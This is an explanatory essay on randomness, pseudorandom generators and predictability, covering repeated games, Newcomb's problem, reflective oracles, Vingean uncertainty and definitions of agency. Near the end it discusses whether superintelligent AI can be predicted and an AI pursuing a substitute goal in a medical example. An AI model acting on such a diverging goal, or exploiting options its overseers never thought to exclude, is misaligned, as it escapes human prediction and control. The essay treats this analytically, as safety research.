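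Even in an endless game, players need only finitely many coin tosses if later rounds matter less. Suppose each round is worth 1% less than the one before. If both players toss a coin in each of the first 917 rounds and then follow fixed patterns, neither can gain a cent or more in total by switching strategies.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the main results to every two-player zero-sum game in which equilibrium requires randomness. Players with unlimited computation need random bits in proportion to the number of rounds. Polynomial-time players need as many if one-way functions don't exist, because an efficient opponent can then reconstruct enough of a player's randomness to gain an advantage. How large that advantage can be is an open question. In some games where both sides can gain, a fixed number of random bits is enough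 for any number of rounds, even with unlimited computation.

### Games in which computation costs something

In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), players choose programs instead of moves, and computation reduces their payoffs. In one game, a player sees a long odd number and must decide whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Under standard game theory, the player should work out the answer, because the theory ignores the computation required. If the number is long enough, most people would probably decline to answer.

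A game can lack an equilibrium if players are penalised for randomising. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, 1 point is deducted from a player whose program always makes the same move, and 2 points from a player whose program randomises. Against any opponent, some fixed move scores at least as well on average as randomising before the deduction, and its deduction is smaller, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if neither player randomises, at least one can do better by switching to the move that beats the other's. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, one of which is that randomising carries no penalty.

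A generator makes randomness cheaper. If a coin toss costs one cent, a million tosses cost $10,000, while a 256-bit seed costs $2.56 plus the computation needed to stretch it. A player whose opponent uses a generator could still save the cost of the seed and the computation by always choosing heads, so an exact equilibrium may not exist. But this saving is small, and Halpern and Pass point out that an approximate equilibrium becomes exact if changing strategy costs more than a player could gain from the change.

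They use the same idea to explain why tennis serves and football penalties are not perfectly random. A player's choices only have to look random to an opponent who is willing to do a limited amount of computation.

Players can also share a seed to coordinate their choices. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) considers repeated games in which a group punishes anyone who breaks an agreement. With three or more players, the punishers may need to coordinate their moves without letting the offender predict them. Once someone breaks the agreement, the others use their moves in the game to send one another an encrypted seed. They then produce the same secret instructions from the seed with a pseudorandom function, which is similar to a generator but gives direct access to any part of its output.

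This gives an approximate equilibrium that a computer can find in polynomial time, assuming secure public-key encryption exists. Earlier work had suggested that finding equilibria in such games was intractable, but that work allowed players to deviate in ways that need unlimited computation.

Programs with a built-in secret are a problem here too, because some short program contains the secret key that matches a player's published encryption key. Halpern and colleagues therefore have players change keys regularly in the version of their strategy that must remain an equilibrium after any sequence of moves.

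*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) considers a version of matching pennies in which one player seals a choice in an envelope, the other guesses it, and the first then opens the envelope. Players without envelopes can use a commitment scheme, an encrypted message that fixes a choice without revealing it to a polynomial-time opponent. An opponent with unlimited computation can read the choice from the message. Equilibria of the envelope game correspond to equilibria of the encrypted game if only polynomial-time deviations count and negligible gains don't matter. If negligible gains did matter, there might be no best strategy, because a program that spends slightly longer on decryption may always do slightly better.

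### Casinos and computable gamblers

Requiring a predictor to be computable restricts it much less than limiting its running time. A sequence is computably random if no computable betting strategy can turn a finite starting sum into unlimited wealth without borrowing. The output of a generator with a fixed seed is never computably random, because a computable strategy can wait until it has found the seed and then win every bet. Only an uncomputable sequence can therefore defeat every computable strategy.

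Whether a gambler can profit from a pattern also depends on the bets the casino allows. *How to Gamble Against All Odds* (Bavly and Peretz, 2013) describes a casino owner who chooses red or black so that a cousin gets rich and no other gambler does. Suppose the cousin may bet $1 or $2 and a single rival may bet only $1. The cousin always bets on red, staking $2 until the first loss and $1 after that.

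The casino chooses red until the cousin is more than $3 ahead, and then black once. After that, it always chooses the colour the rival didn't bet on, or red if the rival doesn't bet. The rival can afford to lose only finitely often. The cousin stays ahead and gains $1 whenever the rival doesn't bet.

The plan fails if the rival can copy the cousin's bets in proportion, for example by doubling every one. The proportion doesn't always have to be exact. A gambler limited to $1 a bet can copy one with no limit by dividing each of the other's bets by the other's current wealth whenever that wealth exceeds $1. If both start with the same amount and the other gambler reaches $1 million, the copier has at least $14.80. The copier's wealth grows only as the logarithm of the other's, but it still grows without limit if the other's does.

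### Reasons to randomise

By a standard Bayesian argument, no agent needs to randomise. If the expected value is 10 cents for choosing heads and −10 cents for choosing tails, choosing between them with a fair coin has an expected value of zero. A random choice averages the values of its options, so it can't be worth more than the best of them.

In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) accepts this argument for an agent that has a probability for every relevant possibility and can follow any plan. He assumes that randomising doesn't itself change how the opponent behaves. He also gives two reasons why a real agent may still randomise.

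An agent may randomize because it lacks time or knowledge. A footballer about to take a penalty may have no reliable way to predict the goalkeeper, and may suspect that the goalkeeper is better at predicting. A random kick goes the unexpected way at least half the time, so it may be the best option the player can find in time. A secure generator provides this protection against any efficient opponent who doesn't have the seed.

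The other is limited memory, which applies even to an agent with unlimited time to choose its strategy in advance. In one of Icard's examples, an agent watches coin tosses and has to decide whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. It can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic rule is to start with 99% and switch permanently to 90% at the first tail.

| Tosses seen | Correct guesses without randomness |
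|---|---|
| 100 | 68% |
| 200 | 57% |
| 500 | About 50% |

An agent that randomises can instead return to the 99% guess after about 3% of the heads it sees. It is then right about 77% of the time, however long the sequence continues.

Icard's other example is a driver who passes 35 stop signs, each with a 10% chance that a police officer is watching. A ticket costs 20 units, and stopping K times costs 1.1^K because wear on the car accumulates. The best plan is to ignore three signs, which costs 27.1 units on average. Always stopping costs 28.1. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can ignore each sign with 10% probability, at an average cost of 27.4.

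A generator is little use to this driver, because running one requires memory for its state. Without that memory, it would give the same bit at every sign. A secure generator needs far more memory than the two bits it would take to count how many of the first three signs the driver has ignored. The driver's lack of memory is therefore a reason to use an outside source of randomness, such as whether a clock shows an odd or even second.

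Pigeons seem to randomise when a fixed pattern would take too much memory. In a 1993 experiment that Icard describes, they received food for pressing a left and a right key so that all sequences of a given length occurred equally often. When the length was one, they learned to alternate, and when it was two, they learned to repeat left, left, right, right. When it was three, the shortest pattern that works has eight presses, and no pigeon learned it. Almost all pressed the keys in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from random.

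### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that action would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer change what is in the closed box.

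An agent could use a pseudorandom generator to choose its actions. An efficient predictor that doesn't have the seed can't do noticeably better than guessing the more likely action. If the predictor has a complete copy of the agent, including the seed, it can run the copy and predict every choice.

| How the agent chooses | Predictor without the seed | Predictor with the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
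| Always both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Generator, one box 50% of the time | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Generator, one box 51% of the time | $1,000,490 | $510,490 |

The third row assumes that a predictor without the seed guesses at random. The agent then earns about half as much as one that always takes one box, even though the predictor is right only 50% of the time. In the last row, the predictor without the seed is most accurate if it always expects the agent to take one box, so it always puts the million in that box. The agent gets the million every time and the extra $1,000 in 49% of cases. Against a predictor with the seed, the same strategy costs the agent almost half a million dollars on average.

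Unlimited computation alone doesn't help a predictor guess an agent's first choice after a fresh random seed. But after seeing a few hundred choices from the same generator, a predictor with unlimited computation could identify a 256-bit seed and predict all the later choices.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that forbidding randomisation would be odd because it is a common strategy in games, although people facing the standard problem usually have no reason to use it. The paper also notes that a person might randomise through mental operations rather than a physical process. For example, a person could work through a pseudorandom generator in their head, and a predictor that could reproduce those operations would know the result.

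In another version of the problem, it doesn't matter who has the seed, because the predictor knows only the probability p that the agent will take one box, and fills the box with probability p. The agent's average payment is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is highest when p is 1, but causal decision theory still recommends a p of 0.

Randomising is more clearly worthwhile when the predictor is an enemy. In the Death in Damascus problem, someone flees to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city it predicts they will choose. According to *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), evidential decision theory recommends tossing a coin whose outcome Death can't predict, which gives an even chance of survival. A secure pseudorandom generator would work almost as well if Death had limited computing power and didn't know the seed, but it would offer no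 protection if Death knew the seed.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

An agent with more computing power than the predictor can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the closed box before choosing. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. But a much weaker predictor can foresee this by simple reasoning, without running the agent's simulation, so it leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent unable to simulate the predictor might have taken only the closed box and received $1 million.

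*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, credits the problem to Gary Drescher and a formal model of it to Vladimir Slepnev. The post describes two cases in which the agent and the predictor search for proofs about each other. One uses the standard axioms of arithmetic, with no limit on proof length. The other uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which prove that arithmetic's theorems are true, but has a fixed limit on proof length. The agent looks for a proof that some action earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

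If the agent has the stronger axioms, it can prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor proves that it will. Taking one box therefore earns $1 million, so the agent takes one box and finds it full.

If the predictor has the stronger axioms, the agent can work through the predictor's entire limited search and learn its result. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000, and if it is empty, only that taking both earns $1,000. The agent takes both in either case. The predictor can prove this with a short argument, so it leaves the box empty.

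A comment on the post partly defends this agent. The agent can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it may have no good reason to trust the prediction.

In a repeated game, the agent could learn that the box is usually full when it takes one box and runs only programs that the predictor has enough computing power to simulate. It would then have reason to limit its computation and stay predictable. If it chose its actions with a secure generator and a secret seed, it would lose the benefit of being predictable.

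### Opponents as powerful as AIXI

*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that AIXI considers all computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses generally don't include an environment that contains another AIXI. If two AIXI agents play matching pennies, the error bound for computable sequences gives neither agent any guarantee. An opponent that can calculate M's forecasts can also choose the bit to which M gives the lower probability every time, as in the diagonal construction that defeats M.

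Bounded agents have a similar problem. A predictor that considers every program that runs in n² steps usually needs more than n² steps to weigh them all, so it is not one of its own hypotheses. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Vanessa Kosoy describes such an agent as "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. A Bayesian agent learns to predict other agents if its initial beliefs give their actual behaviour positive probability, a "grain of truth". The problem is to find a large set of possible behaviours that also includes the behaviour of Bayesian agents who reason about that set.

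### Reflective oracles

Programs that predict one another can run into a version of the liar's paradox. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) gives the example of a program that outputs 0 if it predicts that it will output 1, and otherwise outputs 1, so no definite prediction it makes about its output can be right.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Given a program and a probability p, it reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Its answer must be correct unless the program's probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

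Suppose the paradoxical program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would fail in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Similarly, two players who use the oracle to predict each other in matching pennies each choose heads half the time.

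Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used these oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their set of hypotheses contains every environment that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. Bayesian agents that use the oracle are such programs, so the set includes environments that contain other agents of equal power.

An agent that learns to predict other agents may still not learn to act well, because it may never try the actions that would correct its beliefs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. These agents converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable environment with several agents, even if they don't initially know its rules.

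Some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to agents with more than two possible actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reflective-oracle approach as excellent, but its reliance on unlimited computation as a serious limitation. An agent with a reflective oracle could predict any generator with a fixed seed, so the approach doesn't describe players who depend on secure generators.

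### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI predicts what it will observe but treats its own actions as free choices outside the world. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their own actions, and their hypotheses describe universes that include the agents themselves. With reflective oracles, the true universe is among these hypotheses (the "grain of truth" property), so the agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

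An agent of this kind can use its own choices as evidence about similar agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that expects its twin to choose as it does will cooperate. Under causal decision theory, an agent should defect, because its choice doesn't cause its twin's.

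The work's main result is that these agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's strategy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of other agents. A preference for short programs gives such relations a higher prior probability, because a program that describes two similar agents can be shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents.

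A generator can also fail to protect an agent against its own copy. If Ann and Ben are copies that take their choices from the same generator with the same seed, their coins always match and Ann wins every round without predicting anything. Ben can easily detect this by comparing her choices with his own. If the copies have independent random seeds, each wins about half the time, and if the generator is also secure, an efficient observer can't tell from their choices that they both use it.

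## When an agent's behaviour counts as predictable

An agent that takes its actions from a secure generator is predictable to anyone who has the seed, but not to an efficient observer who lacks it. A claim that its behaviour is predictable should therefore specify the predictor. Accounts that equate randomness with unpredictability, such as Eagle's (2005) *Randomness is unpredictability*, also need to specify who is predicting and how. Calude and Longo (2015), in *Classical, quantum and biological randomness as relative unpredictability*, treat unpredictability as relative to a theory and a way of measuring. Schubert calls an infinite sequence unpredictable if no computable predictor achieves a log loss far below that of always assigning probability one half. By that standard every generator with a fixed seed is predictable, because some computable predictor has the seed built in.

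### A definition with five parameters

Whether a feature of an agent's behaviour is predictable depends on the class of predictors, the information they have, the time allowed and the accuracy required. The feature is predictable if a single method in the class can use that information to forecast it within the time allowed and before it occurs, with the required accuracy on average over all possibilities consistent with the information.

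- The class of predictors might be people without computers, polynomial-time programs or all programs.
- The information might be the agent's past actions, its code, its seed or its goal.
- The time might be a number of steps or a deadline, such as the moment when the agent acts.
- The feature might be the next action, the number of times the agent does something, or the result it brings about.
- The accuracy might be a share of correct guesses or a log loss.

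The words "one method" and "on average" exclude a predictor that happens to have the right secret seed built in. Accuracy must also be compared with a baseline. For example, the forecast "it will choose heads or tails" is always right for an agent that tosses a coin to decide, but it is equally right for every other agent with those two options.

### Four agents

We can compare a thermostat and a chess engine with an agent that presses one of two buttons according to the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, first with a published seed and then with a secret one.

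| Agent | Feature | What the predictor has | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, published seed | Next action | Code and seed | Yes |
| Generator, secret seed | Next action | Code and past actions | Not in polynomial time |
| Generator, secret seed | Share of ones in a million actions | Code | Yes, almost always to within 0.2 percentage points |
| Thermostat | When the heating next comes on | The temperature setting | Only roughly |
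| Thermostat | Room temperature | The temperature setting | Yes |
| Chess engine | Next move | The rules and some skill at chess | Partly |
| Chess engine | Next move | A copy of the engine and a faster computer | Yes, if the engine doesn't randomise |
| Chess engine | Winner against a novice | The engine's record | Yes |

When the seed is public, a predictor can run the generator days ahead, since nothing that happens in the meantime affects its output. The chess engine's move depends on the opponent's last move, so a predictor can't finish the calculation until it knows that move, unless it has prepared for every possible one. If it has to wait for the move, a predictor running at the same speed as the engine will reach the answer no sooner than the engine does. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) describes Seth Lloyd's proof of a similar limit, that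 any general method for working out what a decision-making program will decide within a given time must sometimes take longer than that time.

The thermostat needs very little calculation. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* points out that someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can forecast the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on. That depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The forecaster lacks this information, and more computing power would not supply it.

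Whether an agent's actions are surprising also depends on the range of actions considered. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the board.

### "A short program produces it, so it is predictable"

The four agents are a useful check on two common arguments. One of them runs as follows.

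1. A short program produces the behaviour.
2. The behaviour therefore has a short description.
3. Anyone with that description and enough time can work out the behaviour.
4. The behaviour is therefore predictable.

The first three statements are true of the agent with a secret seed, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an observer may have neither the description nor enough time to find it. The argument does succeed for the universal predictor M, which needs no description in advance and has no time limit, in the sense that M eventually stops making errors.

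*Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* (2009) notes that sequences with the same Kolmogorov complexity can differ in predictability, and vice versa. Suppose one agent chooses its first 256 actions by coin toss and then presses 0 forever, while another chooses all its actions with a secure pseudorandom generator and a 256-bit seed. Both behaviours have descriptions only a little longer than 256 bits. Over a million actions, an efficient predictor that knows both rules makes about 128 errors on the first agent and about 500,000 on the second.

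Having the description may not be enough either, as with the distant digits of π that nobody has time to compute.

### "Nobody can guess the next action, so it is unpredictable"

The opposite argument also has four steps.

1. Nobody can guess the agent's next action better than chance.
2. The next action is therefore unpredictable.
3. If every single action is unpredictable, so is the behaviour as a whole.
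4. The behaviour is therefore unpredictable.

A sequence may be predictable even if everyone who has tried to guess it has failed, because other predictors might succeed. People see no pattern in the bits of a congruential generator, yet a short calculation can recover its state. Even if no efficient method can predict a generator's output from earlier bits, someone who has the seed can compute it.

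To call an agent's behaviour as a whole predictable or unpredictable is to treat one feature of it as if it were all of them. In "Belief in Intelligence", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, even without knowing where the journey starts.

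The share of ones in a million actions from a secure generator is easy to predict, but whether the number of ones is odd or even is as hard to predict as a coin toss.

### Vingean uncertainty

Unlike the generator, the chess engine and the driver choose their actions to bring about a result. An observer of such an agent can become less confident about what it will do and more confident about the outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he could not write a convincing story about someone far more intelligent than himself.

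Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Its programmers couldn't predict all its moves, but they knew that it would try to win and was good at it.

A belief about an agent's skill can be informative even when it doesn't change the forecast of any single move. In Yudkowsky's example of Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, an amateur can only guess what a good move would be, and so makes the same move forecasts for both players. For the amateur, believing that Kasparov is stronger means giving a higher probability to final positions in which he has won.

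To distinguish this from ordinary randomness, Arbital introduces RandomBlue, a player that chooses each move at random using an observer's probabilities for what Deep Blue would play in that position. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but Deep Blue will win and RandomBlue will probably lose. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a version based on his own guesses about Kasparov's moves. He expects he could easily beat it, although Kasparov would crush him.

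Suppose that on each turn the observer assigns a total probability of 2% to moves that would lose the game. Deep Blue almost never makes such a move. RandomBlue makes one about once every 50 turns, so it has about a 55% chance of making at least one in 40 turns.

A move that the observer thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something the observer missed, and the observer should expect to lose sooner.

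### What separates skill from noise

This combination of beliefs violates the laws of probability. Forecasts for every move in every position determine the probability of each complete game, and therefore of a win. If the forecasts for Deep Blue and RandomBlue are identical, a perfectly coherent observer must give them the same chance of winning. Real observers can't add up the probabilities of all possible games, so they rely on a separate belief about Deep Blue's ability.

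An efficient observer has no reason to hold a separate belief of this kind about a secure generator, because no efficient test distinguishes the generator's output from coin tosses. But the result of a chess game is an efficient test that clearly distinguishes Deep Blue from RandomBlue, so the hybrid argument from the section on secure generators applies.

Suppose Deep Blue beats the observer in 95% of games, RandomBlue beats the observer in 5%, and each game lasts 40 moves. Let Deep Blue play the first i moves of a game and RandomBlue the rest. As i rises from 0 to 40, the chance of beating the observer rises from 5% to 95%, an average of 2.25 percentage points per move. Deep Blue therefore tends to choose moves after which even RandomBlue would win more often. An observer with enough time could identify these moves by playing out many games with RandomBlue's moves, and could then improve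 its forecasts by giving them a higher probability. An efficient observer can't do the same for a secure generator, because it can't guess the next bit with a probability noticeably above one half.

Calibration doesn't reveal the difference. "Expected Creative Surprises" points out that an observer who gives each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37 is perfectly calibrated, whoever is playing. Always giving a generator's next bit a probability of one half is also calibrated, and takes just as little skill.

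Commenters on "Belief in Intelligence" objected that a ball in a pinball machine also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, and nobody credits it with intelligence. One reply was that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to predict that the ball will fall into the hole. An amateur can't predict that Kasparov will win just from the probabilities he gives to Kasparov's moves, so he also has to know what Kasparov is trying to do.

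The thermostat fits between these cases. Its goal explains the steady temperature, and how it chooses its actions is no mystery. Predictable results with unpredictable steps are therefore evidence that a system steers towards a goal, but not that it is highly intelligent.

Arbital allows for exceptions in very simple, closed domains. In noughts and crosses, many people know the best play, so no opponent can surprise them with a better move.

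### Incompressible behaviour as a mark of agency

Some definitions of an agent require its behaviour to be unpredictable. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, starts from the idea that something whose behaviour follows a short formula is not an agent. On this view, the Kolmogorov complexity of an agent's history must grow in proportion to time.

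Kapelko sees a conflict between the first idea and the common view of agents as optimisers. An ideal optimiser always takes the best action, so it is predictable and therefore not an agent under that idea. Kapelko solves this by identifying the agent with its accumulated experience as well as its code. To predict the agent, an observer would need a record of everything that has happened to it. The full definition combines curiosity with a drive to keep many options open, and Kapelko concedes that its formal grounds are weak.

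A pseudorandom generator is a good test of the complexity requirement. If an agent chooses its actions with a generator whose code and seed take 2,000 bits, describing its first 10^12 actions takes only about 40 more bits, to specify where to stop. The agent therefore fails the requirement, even if no efficient observer can predict its actions. An agent that tosses a physical coin for every action meets the requirement, although it pursues no goal.

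A thermostat might pass too, because random changes in the weather would affect when it switches on. Measuring the complexity of the actions given everything the agent has observed would exclude the thermostat, but it would also exclude every deterministic program, including Deep Blue. Such a program's actions are determined by its code and its observations, and the code doesn't get longer over time. Kapelko therefore can't defend the requirement by appealing to accumulated experience.

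Kapelko takes the requirement from Azadi's *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), which argues that a deterministic system can generate new information because the complexity of its history, given its starting state, grows at least in proportion to time. The generator is a counterexample, because its rule, starting state and number of steps are enough to reproduce its history. Of these, only the number of steps takes more bits to write down as the history gets longer, and it takes just one more bit each time it doubles. Azadi wants to describe how the system looks to an observer with limited resources. Time-bounded entropy measures that, and for a secure generator it does grow by almost one bit per output bit.

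Azadi's main theorem is that for any autonomous agent, some question about its future is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every starting state. The proof concerns whether an agent that can simulate any computer program will ever reach a certain state. Undecidability is different from having unpredictable actions, because an observer can easily work out such an agent's next step by running it for one step. Conversely, a generator with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so an algorithm can answer every question about whether it will reach a given state, yet its next bit may be practically impossible to predict.

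Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility differs from unpredictability. A process is irreducible if there is no shortcut to its later states. In a formal version that Krumm and Müller describe, every efficient program for the nth value must essentially compute all the earlier ones. A generator that encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on does not meet this condition, because anyone with the seed can get the millionth output by encrypting 1,000,000. The same output may still be unpredictable to someone without the seed.

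### Agency that survives prediction

Publishing the seed makes an agent's actions predictable without changing how the agent works. If agency required unpredictability, an agent could therefore lose its agency just because someone published the seed.

In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, Clech (2026) accepts a consequence of this sort. In Clech's account, an act must be the event that first settles which of several possible continuations will occur. If a predictor in contact with the agent already has the exact answer, the act only carries out what was already settled. Clech also requires that earlier causes leave the act open, and a generator fails this condition whether its seed is public or secret. Clech compares this account with that of Christian List, who defines free will by intentions, alternative possibilities and causal control, and doesn't require unpredictability.

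Krumm and Müller look for a kind of freedom that would survive a successful prediction. They imagine a cook who makes a Canadian omelette one morning because he remembers his late wife. Researchers have scanned his flat the night before, and a computer locked in a safe works out what he will make. Krumm and Müller argue that his freedom depends on whether the calculation had to include something that corresponds to his memories, not on whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast. If the calculation did have to include this, he is still the source of the decision, because the prediction contains a copy of the relevant part of him.

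They conjecture, but have not proved, that predicting most programs requires a step-by-step copy of this kind. The simplest version of the conjecture is false, because a program might compute an enormous prime number and then print nothing, and a predictor could recognise this and skip the calculation.

*Vingean Agency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead treats one kind of agency as relative to the observer. Bob sees Alice as an agent of this kind if he thinks she knows everything he knows and more, so that her goal is his best guide to her behaviour. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes there is probably cheese on the left. Once he understands her well enough to predict each step, he no longer sees her as this kind of agent. In the post's example, someone who hasn't studied how ants search for food just sees them "find the food". A comment adds that the same system may look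 like an agent when computing power is scarce and not when it is plentiful.

On this relative view, unpredictability still isn't enough. Bob can't predict the output of a generator with a secret seed, and he knows of no goal that would help him forecast the results of its actions.

### Yampolskiy's argument

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a system more intelligent than any person will do, even if they know its final goals.

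1. Suppose a person can accurately predict all the decisions of such a system.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the system.
4. By definition, the system is more intelligent than any person, which is a contradiction.

A person who can predict a system's decisions can make the same decisions, but the argument that they are therefore as intelligent as the system is convincing only if they work out the decisions unaided. Someone who secretly receives Deep Blue's moves in advance can play as well as Deep Blue without understanding chess. Similarly, a person with a copy of the system and a fast enough computer could predict its decisions by running the copy.

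Yampolskiy's proof rules out only predicting every decision, so it is consistent with a person predicting 99% of them. He accepts that forecasts can be better than chance and that overall results may be predictable. The paper also cites work on processes whose large-scale behaviour can be predicted without simulating every step, even though their details cannot.

Unpredictability also doesn't measure intelligence. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how surprising a system will be from the difference in intelligence between it and its predictor. A secure generator is a counterexample, because it can be a few lines of code with no intelligence, yet no efficient predictor, however capable, can predict its output. A very intelligent system might also be easy to predict, for instance if it always did what it had announced.

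Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but the proof doesn't establish this. An observer may be able to predict that an agent will behave safely without knowing its exact actions, just as the novice knows that the chess program won't knock over the board. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program has that behaviour.

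There is a better reason for concern in open-ended domains, where a more knowledgeable agent may find options that observers would never have thought to exclude, because it uses facts they don't know. The rules of chess define every possible action, but Yampolskiy quotes the example of human psychology, where nobody has a complete list and people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another.

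### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Sometimes an observer can't predict an agent even with unlimited computing power and complete records of its past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove exact limits on such prediction. They assume that the agent acts as if it used a model of cause and effect to choose the action with the best average outcome, and that this model is correct about the effects of each decision in the environment where the agent was observed. The observer knows that these assumptions hold but can't look inside the agent.

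The observer then tries to predict what the agent will do after a change in the environment. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, and the records show the following results.

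| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Good results with A | Good results with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Level 0 | 60% | 33% | 33% |

Treatment B is better overall, so the AI chooses B. Suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The records show how the 40% of patients who were already at that level respond, but not how the other 60% would respond if the second drug moved them there.

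If B would help all of those other patients and A none of them, B succeeds in 100% of cases and A in 20%. If A would help all of them and B none, A succeeds in 80% and B in 40%. The records are consistent with both possibilities and anything in between, so the AI's model might assume any of them. Its estimate of B's success rate minus A's could therefore be anywhere from -40 to 80 percentage points, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

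Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision after such a fixed change exactly when another decision's worst case is better than the first decision's best case. In the example, B leads A by 50 points among the patients already at level 1. The observer could rule out A if more than two thirds of the patients had been at that level, because the unknown patients would then be too few to reverse the lead.

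Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range. But if the agent learns only that something about a certain variable has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. Information about the new population helps. When 90% of the new patients are known to be at level 1, but the cause of the change is unknown, the proven limit on B's lead is minus 55 points, which is still not enough to rule out A.

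The results also cover an agent's beliefs about fairness, where a decision is fair to a person if the agent thinks the result would have been equally good had that person belonged to another group. If results are scored from 0 to 1, the differences consistent with the agent's behaviour always span a range of width 1 that includes zero. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that an agent intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to being fair. An agent's beliefs about the harm it causes are easier to narrow down, but still can't be determined exactly.

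Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs may differ from the recorded frequencies by up to 0.1 in total, the lower limit on B's lead falls from minus 40 points to minus 55. If the AI pursues a substitute goal that usually but not always matches the recorded one, the limit falls to minus 64 in one version of the example. Knowing something about which variables influence others can raise the limit again.

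The universal predictor M would have the same difficulty with the medical AI. It could give more weight to the shorter of two causal models that fit the records, but the AI might have the other one. M's error bound doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't limit when the errors occur. A generator's past output soon identifies the seed, leaving only the computation needed to find it, but no amount of computation on the old records reveals which model the medical AI has. The observer has to examine the AI's internal workings or see what it does with patients who take the second drug.
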